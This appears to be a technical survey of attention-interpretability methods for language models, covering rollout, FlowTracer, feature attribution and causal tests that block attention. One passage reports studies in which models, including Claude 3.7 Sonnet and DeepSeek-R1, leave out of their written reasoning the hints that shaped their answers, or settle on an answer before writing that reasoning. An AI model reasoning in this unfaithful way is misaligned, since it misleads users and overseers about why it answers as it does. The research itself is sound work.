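In the earlier three-token model, mixing gives the answer position weights of 0.05 for the question, 0.25 for the prompt and 0.70 for itself. The prompt has 0.40 for the question and 0.60 for itself. Over two layers, the answer's total share from the question is

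$$0.05\times1+0.25\times0.40+0.70\times0.05=0.185 .$$

The middle term, 0.10, comes from the route through the prompt. It is more than half of the total, although direct attention from the answer position to the question is small.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the final layer's correlation with the word-replacement test from 0.29 to 0.71, but the improvement doesn't seem to be general. In a pretrained sentiment model, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout had a correlation of 0.13 with input gradients, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

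Abnar and Zuidema point out that rollout also has a problem in decoders. Because of the mask, weight moves towards the start of the text in every layer, and none of it can leave the first token. If the second token divides its attention equally between the first token and itself in every layer, it keeps 0.75 of its own share each time. After 40 layers, it keeps only 0.00001, and rollout assigns the rest to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

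*AtMan* (2023) introduces a method based on changing attention and also tests an adapted version of rollout on generative models. On SQuAD, a reading test, rollout's average precision in finding the relevant text was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan. Rollout follows attention regardless of what the model predicts, so it credits paths that don't affect the answer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "flow" to mean what the rollout calculation propagates, which is not exactly what happens to the model's internal vectors.

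#### FlowTracer

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* presents FlowTracer, which keeps only paths that lead to the answer. By default, it averages attention over all heads in the middle third of the layers and treats the result as a network in which $W_{ik}$ is the weight that a later token $k$ gives to an earlier token $i$.

The program starts at the answer and works backwards. The answer has a reachability of 1, and every other token has

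$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k).$$

A token that leads nowhere has a reachability of zero. The program then divides each token's outgoing flow according to how much of it can reach the answer:

$$W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)} .$$

These new weights add up to 1, so a token passes on as much flow as it receives. Finally, the program sends one unit of flow from the question and records how much passes through each token, which is the token's throughput.

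Suppose the network has one token each for the question, prompt, rationale and answer. Of the prompt's attention, 0.6 goes to the question. Of the rationale's, 0.2 goes to the question and 0.5 to the prompt. Of the answer's, 0.14 goes to the question, 0.1 to the prompt and 0.6 to the rationale. Each token's remaining attention goes to itself, and FlowTracer leaves that part out.

| Token | Reachability | Division of outgoing flow | Flow received |
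|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 | 48% to prompt, 24% to rationale, 28% to answer | 1 |
| Prompt | 0.4 | 75% to rationale, 25% to answer | 0.48 |
| Rationale | 0.6 | 100% to answer | 0.60 |
| Answer | 1 | | 1 |

The path from question to prompt to rationale to answer carries $0.48\times0.75=0.36$ of the flow, a figure that span averages can't provide. FlowTracer would also distinguish models A and B, because it tracks each prompt token separately.

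FlowTracer averages the layers before tracing paths, which is its main weakness as a record of the model's processing. Suppose that the prompt attends to the question only in layer 20 and the rationale attends to the prompt only in layer 15. FlowTracer would join these into a path, even though the rationale attends to the prompt before the prompt has received the question's information. A network with a separate node for each token in each layer would avoid this error.

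The study tested the scores on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B-Base by masking attention to 20% of the tokens and generating again:

| Tokens masked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The order of the results is good evidence that high-throughput tokens matter more than average. The study calls the effect of masking random tokens minimal, but this masking changed nearly three in ten answers. The two columns are also hard to reconcile. Each GSM8K problem has one right answer, so any correct answer that changes becomes wrong. Unless the study also counted changes of format, at least 31% of the problems must have had wrong answers both before and after the high-flow masking.

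High-flow tokens are often punctuation, line breaks and repeated symbols. Because FlowTracer uses raw attention, some of these tokens may score highly without contributing much content, as punctuation does in BERT. Masking them could still disrupt the model, especially if many heads normally direct spare attention to them. Masking the 20% of tokens with the most raw attention would show whether tracing paths adds anything in this test.

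Some evidence from training suggests that flow is a more useful signal than attention. On five maths benchmarks with short outputs, Qwen3-8B averaged 39.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 41.3% when training gave extra weight to high-attention tokens, and 43.4% when it gave extra weight to high-flow tokens. For Qwen3-4B, giving extra weight only to high-flow punctuation and other delimiters produced most of the gain.

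### The work inside a position

Attention can move information about the 3 and the 4 to the position of "make", but the model still has to multiply them. With fixed attention weights, a head only forms a weighted sum of value vectors, so the multiplication has to involve some other operation. The feed-forward block at that position is an obvious candidate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes feed-forward blocks as combining and refining the information that attention has collected.

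In the bad version of the pencil problem, the model writes that 3 boxes and 4 pencils make 7 pencils. It may have read the same numbers with the same attention weights as in the good version, and then added them. Looking for weak flow from the question would then miss the error.

The gradient passes through the feed-forward blocks and therefore includes their effect, but it only measures how sensitive the loss is to the incoming information. Both calculations may depend strongly on the 3 and the 4, and a high score doesn't distinguish between them.

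This may also help explain why Yuan and colleagues' layer curves for question-to-rationale flow were so similar in good and bad runs. If many GSM8K errors happen after the model has read the right numbers, there is no reason to expect flow to differ much between the two. Splitting the bad runs into arithmetic errors and overlooked facts would test this, because only the runs with overlooked facts should show consistently weaker flow from the relevant words.

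### Tracing features through attention

Some recent methods follow content as well as position. They break a vector into features, which are directions that represent something recognisable, such as a number or a request for an opposite. An attribution graph then estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

Early versions of these graphs had difficulty explaining why a head attended to one token and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding the result to the graph. This is possible because the raw attention score multiplies the query by the key. If $x_i=\sum_m\alpha_mf_m$ and $x_j=\sum_n\beta_nf_n$ are the feature breakdowns of the two positions' vectors, then

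$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}=\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_{m,n}\alpha_m\beta_n\,(W_Qf_m)\cdot(W_Kf_n),$$

apart from biases and any adjustment for position. In the pencil problem, a large term might pair a "needs a number" feature at "make" with a "number" feature at the 4. This would explain why the head reads the 4. Following the value vector would then show which feature it moves.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for matches between queries and keys by dividing the space the two share into a few interpretable parts. A high attention score arises when the query and key align in one of them.

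*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which a model must produce "small" as the opposite of "large". Five connections in late layers carried 80% of the attribution from the features for "large" to the output "small". Features for both "opposite" and "large" influenced the keys. A saliency map might also pick out these connections, but it wouldn't show that the features for "opposite" helped determine what the model read. The model had first been trained further to use fewer attention connections, so the graph is easier to read but describes a modified model.

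Another way to identify a feature's role is to remove it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention into many small heads, removes one feature from the input to the queries or keys, and measures how much the attention pattern changes. It records the largest change across a million tokens, which is a good way to find features that can influence a head but a poor way to estimate how often they do.

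Feature methods would be better than saliency maps for determining whether the prompt passes on the question or the instruction. But they need much more preparation, often including training an extra network for each model, and their results depend on how well the chosen features describe the original vectors. A saliency map needs only a backward pass, so it makes sense to use the map to choose a few connections and then examine their content with a feature method.

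### The rationale and the reasons for the answer

A rationale is faithful if it states the considerations that led the model to its answer. Strong flow from the rationale to the answer doesn't show that the rationale is faithful, because the last sentence of the rationale usually contains the answer, and the model can copy it from there.

Suppose someone adds "My teacher says the answer is 9" to the pencil problem. The model writes "3 boxes of 4 pencils make 14 pencils. 14 minus 5 is 9." and answers 9. The rationale draws on the numbers in the question, and the answer draws on the rationale, so every flow between spans could be strong. But the model may have written the false total of 14 only because it was working towards the teacher's answer.

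Researchers use hints of this kind to test faithfulness by finding cases where the hint influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had influenced them. For some kinds of hint, only 25% of the reasoning was faithful. The paper also describes a 2026 study that used probes to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then continue to write reasoning. Even then, the final answer may draw strongly on the last lines of the rationale.

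The rates depend on how researchers judge the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models and found 69.7% of the reasoning faithful when a Claude Sonnet model judged it, but 82.6% when keyword rules and another language model were used together. The gap was 43 percentage points for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Even at the higher rate, the text omits an influence in about 17% of cases.

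The choice of text matters too. *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged hints in their thinking but left them out of the visible answer. A map like the one by Xu and colleagues could show strong flow from the thinking to a summary that never mentions the hint.

A rationale can't be a complete record of the computation. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* that a written token can carry about 15 bits, while a hidden vector with 2,560 entries of 16 bits each can hold 40,960. Both figures are upper limits, and a model probably uses far less of the vector's capacity. But a faithful rationale needs to include only the considerations that mattered, and one like "my teacher says 9" is short enough to write out.

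In the usual three-span map, the hint is part of the question, so its influence adds to question-to-rationale flow and can make the reasoning look better grounded. If the hint had its own span, signed saliency scores could show whether attention to it made the model's answer more or less probable. The sign matters because attention to a hint may also lead the model to reject it. Researchers should also run the problem without the hint, which needs no gradients and shows directly whether the hint changes the answer.

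## Testing a map by blocking attention

A saliency score estimates how much the loss would change if an attention weight fell to zero. Attention blocking sets the weight to zero and measures the change. Each connection tested needs a new run of the model, so blocking is better suited to checking a few results from a saliency map than to producing the map.

### From a curve to a prediction

Suppose a map shows question-to-prompt flow peaking in the first five layers of a 40-layer model. To test this, the researcher turns it into a prediction that could prove wrong: if the prompt's tokens can't attend to the question in layers 1 to 5, accuracy will fall, and it will fall further than if the same number of weights were blocked elsewhere. The layers, the measure and the control should be fixed in advance. The test then has five steps:

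1. Run the model normally on problems that played no part in drawing the map, and save each text, its answer and the answer's probability.
2. In every head of layers 1 to 5, set the weights in the prompt's rows and the question's columns to zero. In the pencil problem, this removes 114 weights per head, or 22,800 across five layers of 40 heads.
3. Run the model again and record the new answer probability and accuracy.
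4. Do the same with the control weights.
5. Compare the two drops problem by problem.

The map can also predict the size of the change. The predicted change for a block is the negative of the sum of the signed products over all its blocked cells. A 40-layer model has eight separate windows of five layers, so three span flows give 24 blocks. If the measured and predicted changes in loss rank these blocks in much the same order, this supports the whole map and not just one of its peaks. Zhang and Wang's 2026 comparison of gradient estimates with measured effects covered whole heads and neurons, so their error figures can't replace this test.

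### Choices that change the result

A program can block an attention weight before the softmax, by setting its raw score to minus infinity, or after the softmax, by setting the weight itself to zero. Blocking before the softmax renormalises the row, while blocking after it leaves the other weights unchanged. For example, if a prompt token gives 0.95 of its attention to the question, blocking that attention before the softmax makes the token's remaining weights twenty times larger.

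The plain saliency score predicts the effect of blocking attention after the softmax, so blocking there tests the map directly. If blocking before the softmax gives a different result, the result depends on where the displaced attention goes. The first token is often an attention sink, so Yan and colleagues never block it.

The width of the layer window matters because blocking a single layer may have little effect if the same information can reach the prompt in the next one. A wide window prevents this but shows less precisely at which depth the information moves. Shallow and deep windows also aren't directly comparable. In a 40-layer model, a block in layers 1 to 5 can disturb the 35 layers after it, while a block in layers 36 to 40 has no later layers to disturb. A late block also leaves in place any information that reached the prompt in earlier layers. Each window therefore needs a control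 at the same depth.

#### The old rationale or a new one

In a fixed-rationale test, the program feeds in the saved text and changes only the attention. This matches a map whose target is the answer token, but the rationale can hide the effect of blocking. In the pencil problem, the rationale ends with "12 minus 5 is 7", so the model can copy the 7 even if no information from the question reached the prompt.

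In a fresh-generation test, the model writes a new rationale with some attention blocked. This is the right test for the claim that the prompt helps the model reason. To stop flow from the question to the prompt, the program needs to block attention only while the model reads the input, because later positions reuse the keys and values computed then. To stop flow into the rationale, it has to block attention at every new token.

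Fresh generation is also noisier, because one changed word can change the rest of the rationale. Yan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with 45 different worked examples. Only 198 questions had the same outcome, right or wrong, every time. Many answers are evidently easy to change, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence that the blocked connection was especially important. A useful compromise is to keep the rationale fixed and measure the loss on each of its tokens, which would show whether "12" became less probable.

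#### What to block as a control

The control should remove as many attention weights as the test, in the same layers and from similar positions. The removed weights should also have a similar sum, because zeroing a thousand weights of 0.0001 is a much smaller change than zeroing a thousand weights of 0.02. Several random controls are better than one, since the spread of their results shows how much the choice of tokens matters.

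A control is even more necessary when problems were selected because the model solved them. Their accuracy starts at 100%, so any disturbance can only lower it. If problems were selected because the model failed, accuracy starts at 0% and can only rise.

### An invented test

Suppose a researcher has a map of a 40-layer model (the numbers in this example are invented). From the map, the researcher predicts that accuracy will fall if the prompt tokens cannot attend to the question in layers 1 to 5, and that it will also fall if the rationale tokens cannot attend to the prompt in layers 31 to 40. The researcher tests each prediction on 400 new problems, using a six-token prompt.

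| What the program blocks | Layers | Mean probability of the original answer, old rationale | Accuracy, new rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.94 | 70.0% |
| Question to prompt | 1–5 | 0.92 | 57.5% |
| Control: question to the first six rationale tokens | 1–5 | 0.93 | 67.0% |
| Prompt to rationale | 31–40 | 0.94 | 69.0% |
| Control: six random question tokens to rationale | 31–40 | 0.93 | 68.5% |

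The question-to-prompt prediction holds. The question-to-prompt block lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, while a control that removes the same number of weights lowers it by 3, a difference of 9.5 points, or 38 problems. If 54 problems were solved only under the control and 16 only under the question-to-prompt block, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 5.5 to 13.5 points.

The prompt-to-rationale prediction fails because blocking lowers accuracy no more than its control does. If the two conditions disagreed on 40 problems, the interval would still include an extra loss of up to about 2.6 points, so the test rules out a large effect but not a small one.

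With the old rationale, blocking the question-to-prompt flow barely changes the answer's probability. A researcher who ran only that version might wrongly conclude that the flow doesn't matter.

The successful prediction also has more than one explanation. The prompt may carry the question's content to the rationale, or six tokens that can't attend to the question may disrupt the model's processing. Repeating the test with "It's a beautiful day." as the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, the effect wouldn't be specific to an instruction to reason.

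### Label words in GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Wang and colleagues established the design for such tests in 2023. They gave GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) one worked example per class, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", and then a new text to classify. The four datasets covered sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion. They used 1,000 test inputs for each measurement and averaged the results over five random seeds.

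Their map compares three flows. If $I_l(i,j)$ is the saliency in layer $l$ from token $j$ to token $i$, the $p_k$ are the positions of the label words and $q$ is the final position, where the model predicts the label, then the pair sets are

$$C_{wp}=\{(p_k,j): j<p_k\},\qquad C_{pq}=\{(q,p_k)\},\qquad C_{ww}=\{(i,j): j<i\}\setminus(C_{wp}\cup C_{pq}).$$

Each flow is the mean of $I_l$ over its set of pairs. The first runs from the preceding text into the label words, the second from the label words to the final position, and the third, the baseline, covers all other pairs. Wang and colleagues called the label words anchors because the map suggested that these words gather information in shallow layers and that the final position extracts it from them in deep layers.

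#### The blocking test

The test of the gathering stage set every label word's attention to earlier tokens to zero, in the first five layers and then in the last five. The test was repeated on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

Two measures track the effect of blocking attention. Label loyalty is how often the predicted label stays the same. Word loyalty compares the model's five most probable next words before and after blocking, by dividing the number of words the two lists share by the number of distinct words across them. If the lists share three words, word loyalty is 3/7, or 0.43. Word loyalty can detect damage that doesn't change the label. For one news text, blocking attention in the first five layers left the predicted label as "World" but replaced all five top words, which had included "World" and "Politics", with entries such as a line break, "The" and "Google".

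Blocking mattered in the first five layers but hardly at all in the last five, partly because of the architecture. Isolating random non-label words in the first five layers had little effect, which is better evidence because the architecture doesn't require label words to matter more than other words at the same depth. The pattern also held when Wang and colleagues varied the number of blocked layers and when they used labels unrelated in meaning to the classes.

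Random words are a fairly weak control, though. A word in the middle of a review may carry little information, whereas "Sentiment:" stands next to the label in every example. Wang and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that the model also needed such formatting words, so isolating them would have been a stricter control.

#### Attention and the predicted label

For the extraction stage, they relied on the test mentioned earlier, in which the final position's attention to the label words predicted the model's label with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of nearly 0.8 in deep layers. To find where the association built up, they added the AUC's excess over 0.5 across layers:

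$$R_l=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l}(\mathrm{AUC}_i-0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathrm{AUC}_i-0.5)} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers, so $R_l$ is the share reached by layer $l$. This share stayed near zero in shallow layers and rose mainly in the middle and deep ones. This shows that attention and prediction are correlated, but not that attention causes the prediction. A direct test would block the final position's attention to the label words in different windows of layers.

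One of their applications comes closer to such a test. They trained a multiplier for the attention to each label word in each head and layer, using four extra examples per class. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, whereas adding the extra examples to the input lowered it to 46.9%. Attention to the label words can therefore change the answer, but the multipliers may mainly have corrected a preference for certain labels. On the emotion dataset, the unmodified model scored 15.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four labels.

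Blocking attention tests whether the anchors are necessary. To test whether they are also sufficient, Wang and colleagues discarded the examples and kept only the stored vectors of the label and formatting words. GPT2-XL then gave its original label 79.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% when they kept the vectors of random words in place of those of the label words. For GPT-J, the figures were 89.1% and 49.0%. The label words' vectors alone weren't enough, so the anchors can't account for everything the model takes from the examples.

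Wang and colleagues studied only classification with short answers. They list chain-of-thought prompting among the settings they left unexplored.

### What later studies revised

In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied what information the label positions hold. Earlier work had proposed that a model compresses its examples into a single task vector at the final position. If a researcher copies this vector into a run without examples, the model can still do the task.

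Zheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on naming a country's capital and on a task that needs several examples. In the second task, the model saw strings such as "wkc" labelled 0 and "fezffgghijk" labelled 1, and had to work out that strings of six or more characters are labelled 1. It needed more than seven examples to pass 80% accuracy, whereas a single example raised its accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%.

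Copying the task vector worked for capitals but left accuracy on the string task near the 50% expected from guessing. In the middle layers, copying the vectors at all the answer positions into a run whose examples had random answers restored much of the performance on the string task. Each answer position therefore seems to hold part of the rule, and the final position combines the parts. For capitals, the information appeared first at the answer positions and converged on the final position in later layers.

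This refines the anchor account. Information does collect at the label words, but no single position has to hold the whole task. But Zheng and colleagues' claims are a little too broad. They write that copying the answer positions always did better than copying a task vector, even one averaged over the dataset. In a task of sorting digits into high and low, copying the averaged task vector scored 0.62 and copying the answer positions scored 0.60. In a task of comparing two numbers, eight normal examples gave an accuracy of only 0.57, barely above chance.

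*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the preceding examples, which would mean it is not a separate summary of the rule.

The heads involved can also depend on the labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identified a set of heads using arbitrary labels, then tested it with meaningful ones such as "animal" and "food". Keeping only those heads preserved between a quarter and a half of the model's preference for the demonstrated label, depending on the model. In Qwen, another 73 heads in layers 16 to 27 mattered. The largest of these placed 0.4 to 0.7 of their attention on positions whose label matched the answer. A map made from one kind of input can therefore miss routes that matter for another, even if blocking confirms every route on the map.

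### Blocking and tracing in chains of thought

*Focus on Your Question!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test of question-to-rationale flow. It examines commonsense questions that a model answers correctly when it responds directly but gets wrong after writing a rationale. For example, the model could directly answer "protection" when asked what kind of status the bald eagle has. When it wrote a rationale first, it explained that the eagle is a symbol of America and chose "america".

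Li and colleagues used integrated gradients to trace the information flow in LLaMA-2-13B and Baichuan2-13B. Less information flowed from the question to the rationale when the rationale drifted away from the question than when it was correct. Both the flow and the difference between the two cases peaked around layer 15, which they call shallow, although LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers.

This appears to conflict with the 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues, where the layer curves for this flow were similar in good and bad runs. The difference may be due to the kinds of failures studied. Li and colleagues selected cases in which the rationale had lost the point of the question, whereas many errors on maths problems may be arithmetic errors.

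The gap could have other explanations. Li and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint to get correct rationales for the same questions. A control experiment with hints on questions the model already solved produced a smaller gap, so the hint alone doesn't explain it. They also divided the total flow by the number of reasoning steps, not the number of token pairs, so a rationale with longer steps could score higher just because it has more token pairs.

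For the final answer, Li and colleagues added random noise to the output of one component at the positions of one span and measured the relative fall in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as 0.75. Noise in the first attention layer at the question and its options had a large effect in correct runs and a smaller one when the answer had drifted from the rationale. The feed-forward blocks showed no consistent difference between the two cases. This is causal evidence that the answer depended less on the question in the failed runs. But noise at the question's positions disturbs every later token that attends to them, so this test can't show which connection carried the information.

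#### Blocking distracting examples

Yan and colleagues blocked attention in prompts with worked examples. They suspected that some tokens in the examples distract the model by influencing the output before absorbing any context. Computing saliency at every step would have been too slow, so they identified these isolated tokens by how much attention each gave itself. At the default setting, the tenth token of an example counts as isolated in a layer if it gives itself more than 0.1 of its attention. The program then sets the output position's attention to that token to zero in that layer.

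With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on AQuA rose from 40.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more correct answers out of 254. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by less than a percentage point, and the 70-billion-parameter version didn't improve on that benchmark.

To examine the mechanism, Yan and colleagues built two sets of questions from GSM8K. The first had 146 questions that the model solved with each of the 45 worked examples. The second had 347 questions that it solved with more than 90% of the examples, each paired with an example that had led to a wrong answer. Selective blocking improved accuracy on the second set and barely reduced it on the first. Blocking all attention from the output to the example also reduced the distraction, but it lowered accuracy on the first set, and the model less often wrote a rationale before answering.

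The gain on the failed set is partly inevitable. Every run in that set starts out wrong, and most other examples lead to the right answer, so almost any disturbance could correct some runs. The solved set shows that selective blocking does little harm. Blocking an equal number of random example tokens, about 16%, would show whether the method selects the right tokens.

#### Blocking one sentence of a long trace

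Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, blocked attention within the reasoning. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each, averaging 144 sentences per trace. For every sentence, they blocked all later attention to it in every layer and head, kept the text fixed, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed at the tokens of each later sentence.

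The results of blocking attention were compared with those of resampling, which changes no attention weights. The model writes 100 continuations from just after a given sentence and 100 from just before it, where it can write a different sentence instead. A sentence is important to a later one if the later one's meaning appears less often when the model replaces the earlier one.

The two methods agreed only modestly, so a strong effect under one doesn't guarantee a strong effect under the other. Their rank correlation averaged 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27, and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, it averaged 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues didn't expect perfect agreement, because blocking is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling includes everything that follows from a changed sentence.

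None of these three studies blocks the flow of information from the question to the prompt. Yuan and colleagues analyze the flow by comparing saliency scores across layers and heads, also without a blocking test. So none of this work provides a direct causal test of their claim that the prompt must first collect information from the question.

### Where blocking misleads

Blocking attention can put a model in a state that never occurred in training. A prompt token that can't attend to the question in five layers ends up with a vector that no normal text would produce. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the unusual vector rather than the missing information. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

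Replacing information is often more natural than removing it. A researcher could run "Let's think step by step." after a second problem, in which Mia has 2 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 4, and copy the prompt's vectors into the original run. If the model then starts to reason towards 8, the answer to the second problem, those vectors must carry specific content from the question. That would be much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, which can have many causes.

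#### Compensation by later layers

Blocking can also make a connection look less important than it is, because later layers may compensate for what was blocked. This is known as self-repair or the hydra effect. Suppose an early head normally adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer and a later head adds 1. If blocking the early head makes the later one add 2.2, the log-odds fall by only 0.8 instead of 2. Even a model with no backup heads can compensate somewhat, because the normalization step rescales each vector to a standard size, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others.

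To detect compensation, the researcher can save the outputs of the later layers from the normal run and reuse them in the blocked run. In the example, the log-odds would then fall by the full 2. The 0.8 measures how much the model depends on the connection when later layers can compensate, and the 2 measures the connection's direct contribution. A saliency score includes the later layers' response to a small change, but it can miss a backup head that becomes active only after a large one.

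#### Redundant routes

Blocking a route can make it look unimportant if the information also takes another route at the same time. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes this in a model that reads a letter from an image. One route runs directly to the last token of the input through 32 heads, and another runs through the tokens just before it. Blocking the first route left the answer unchanged in 88.2% of cases and blocking the second left it unchanged in 96.4%, but blocking both left it unchanged in only 2.6%.

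Information from the question has two main routes to the rationale, one direct and one through the prompt. Blocking only the direct route is more informative than blocking both, which would leave the model unable to read the problem. In the pencil problem, the program would block attention from the rationale and the answer to the question in every layer, which removes 380 weights per head. It would also block attention to the question from any template markers that follow it. If the model still solved problems well above chance, the information it needed must have come through the prompt.

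The test can confirm that the prompt passes on the question's content, but a failure would be harder to interpret. Six tokens may be too few to hold a whole problem, and the model has never had to work this way.

### Random weights and shuffled spans

The random-weight check is one of two checks that need no blocking and no new text. The researcher replaces the model's parameters with random values of a size typical at the start of training, feeds in the saved texts and draws the map again. A random model can't reason, so any pattern that appears in both maps may come from the architecture or the layout of the text.

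Some saliency patterns also appear in a random model. For example, with the loss on the answer token, question-to-prompt flow falls to zero in the last layer of both trained and random models. The positions of the spans also affect the results. If every token spread its attention evenly over all permitted positions, the average question-to-prompt weight in the pencil problem would be 0.045 and the average question-to-rationale weight 0.031, only because the rationale comes later and its tokens have more positions to attend to.

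Because a random model gives the right answer a tiny probability, its scores have a different scale. The researcher should therefore compare the shapes of the curves, for instance by dividing each curve by its sum, and average over several sets of random parameters.

The check is even more useful for interpreting the gap between good and bad runs. Random parameters contain no information about which texts end in the right answer, so if the good texts still have higher flows, the cause is probably their lengths or the positions of their spans. For 100 saved texts and ten sets of random parameters, the check takes 1,000 forward and backward passes.

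The shuffled-span check keeps the trained model's scores but moves the boundaries of the spans. In the pencil problem, the researcher could treat the last six question tokens, positions 14 to 19, as the prompt and measure the flow into them from positions 1 to 13. This block has 78 cells, the same number as the block from those 13 tokens to the real prompt. If good runs show an equally large gap for the false prompt, the gap isn't specific to the instruction. It might come from the model's confidence, which multiplies every score in the map.

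Neither check can show that a connection is unimportant. A trained model may use a flow that has the same shape in a random model, and the end of a question may matter as much as the prompt. A failed check shows that the pattern on the map would have looked much the same whether or not the model used the connection, so only an intervention can determine whether it does.
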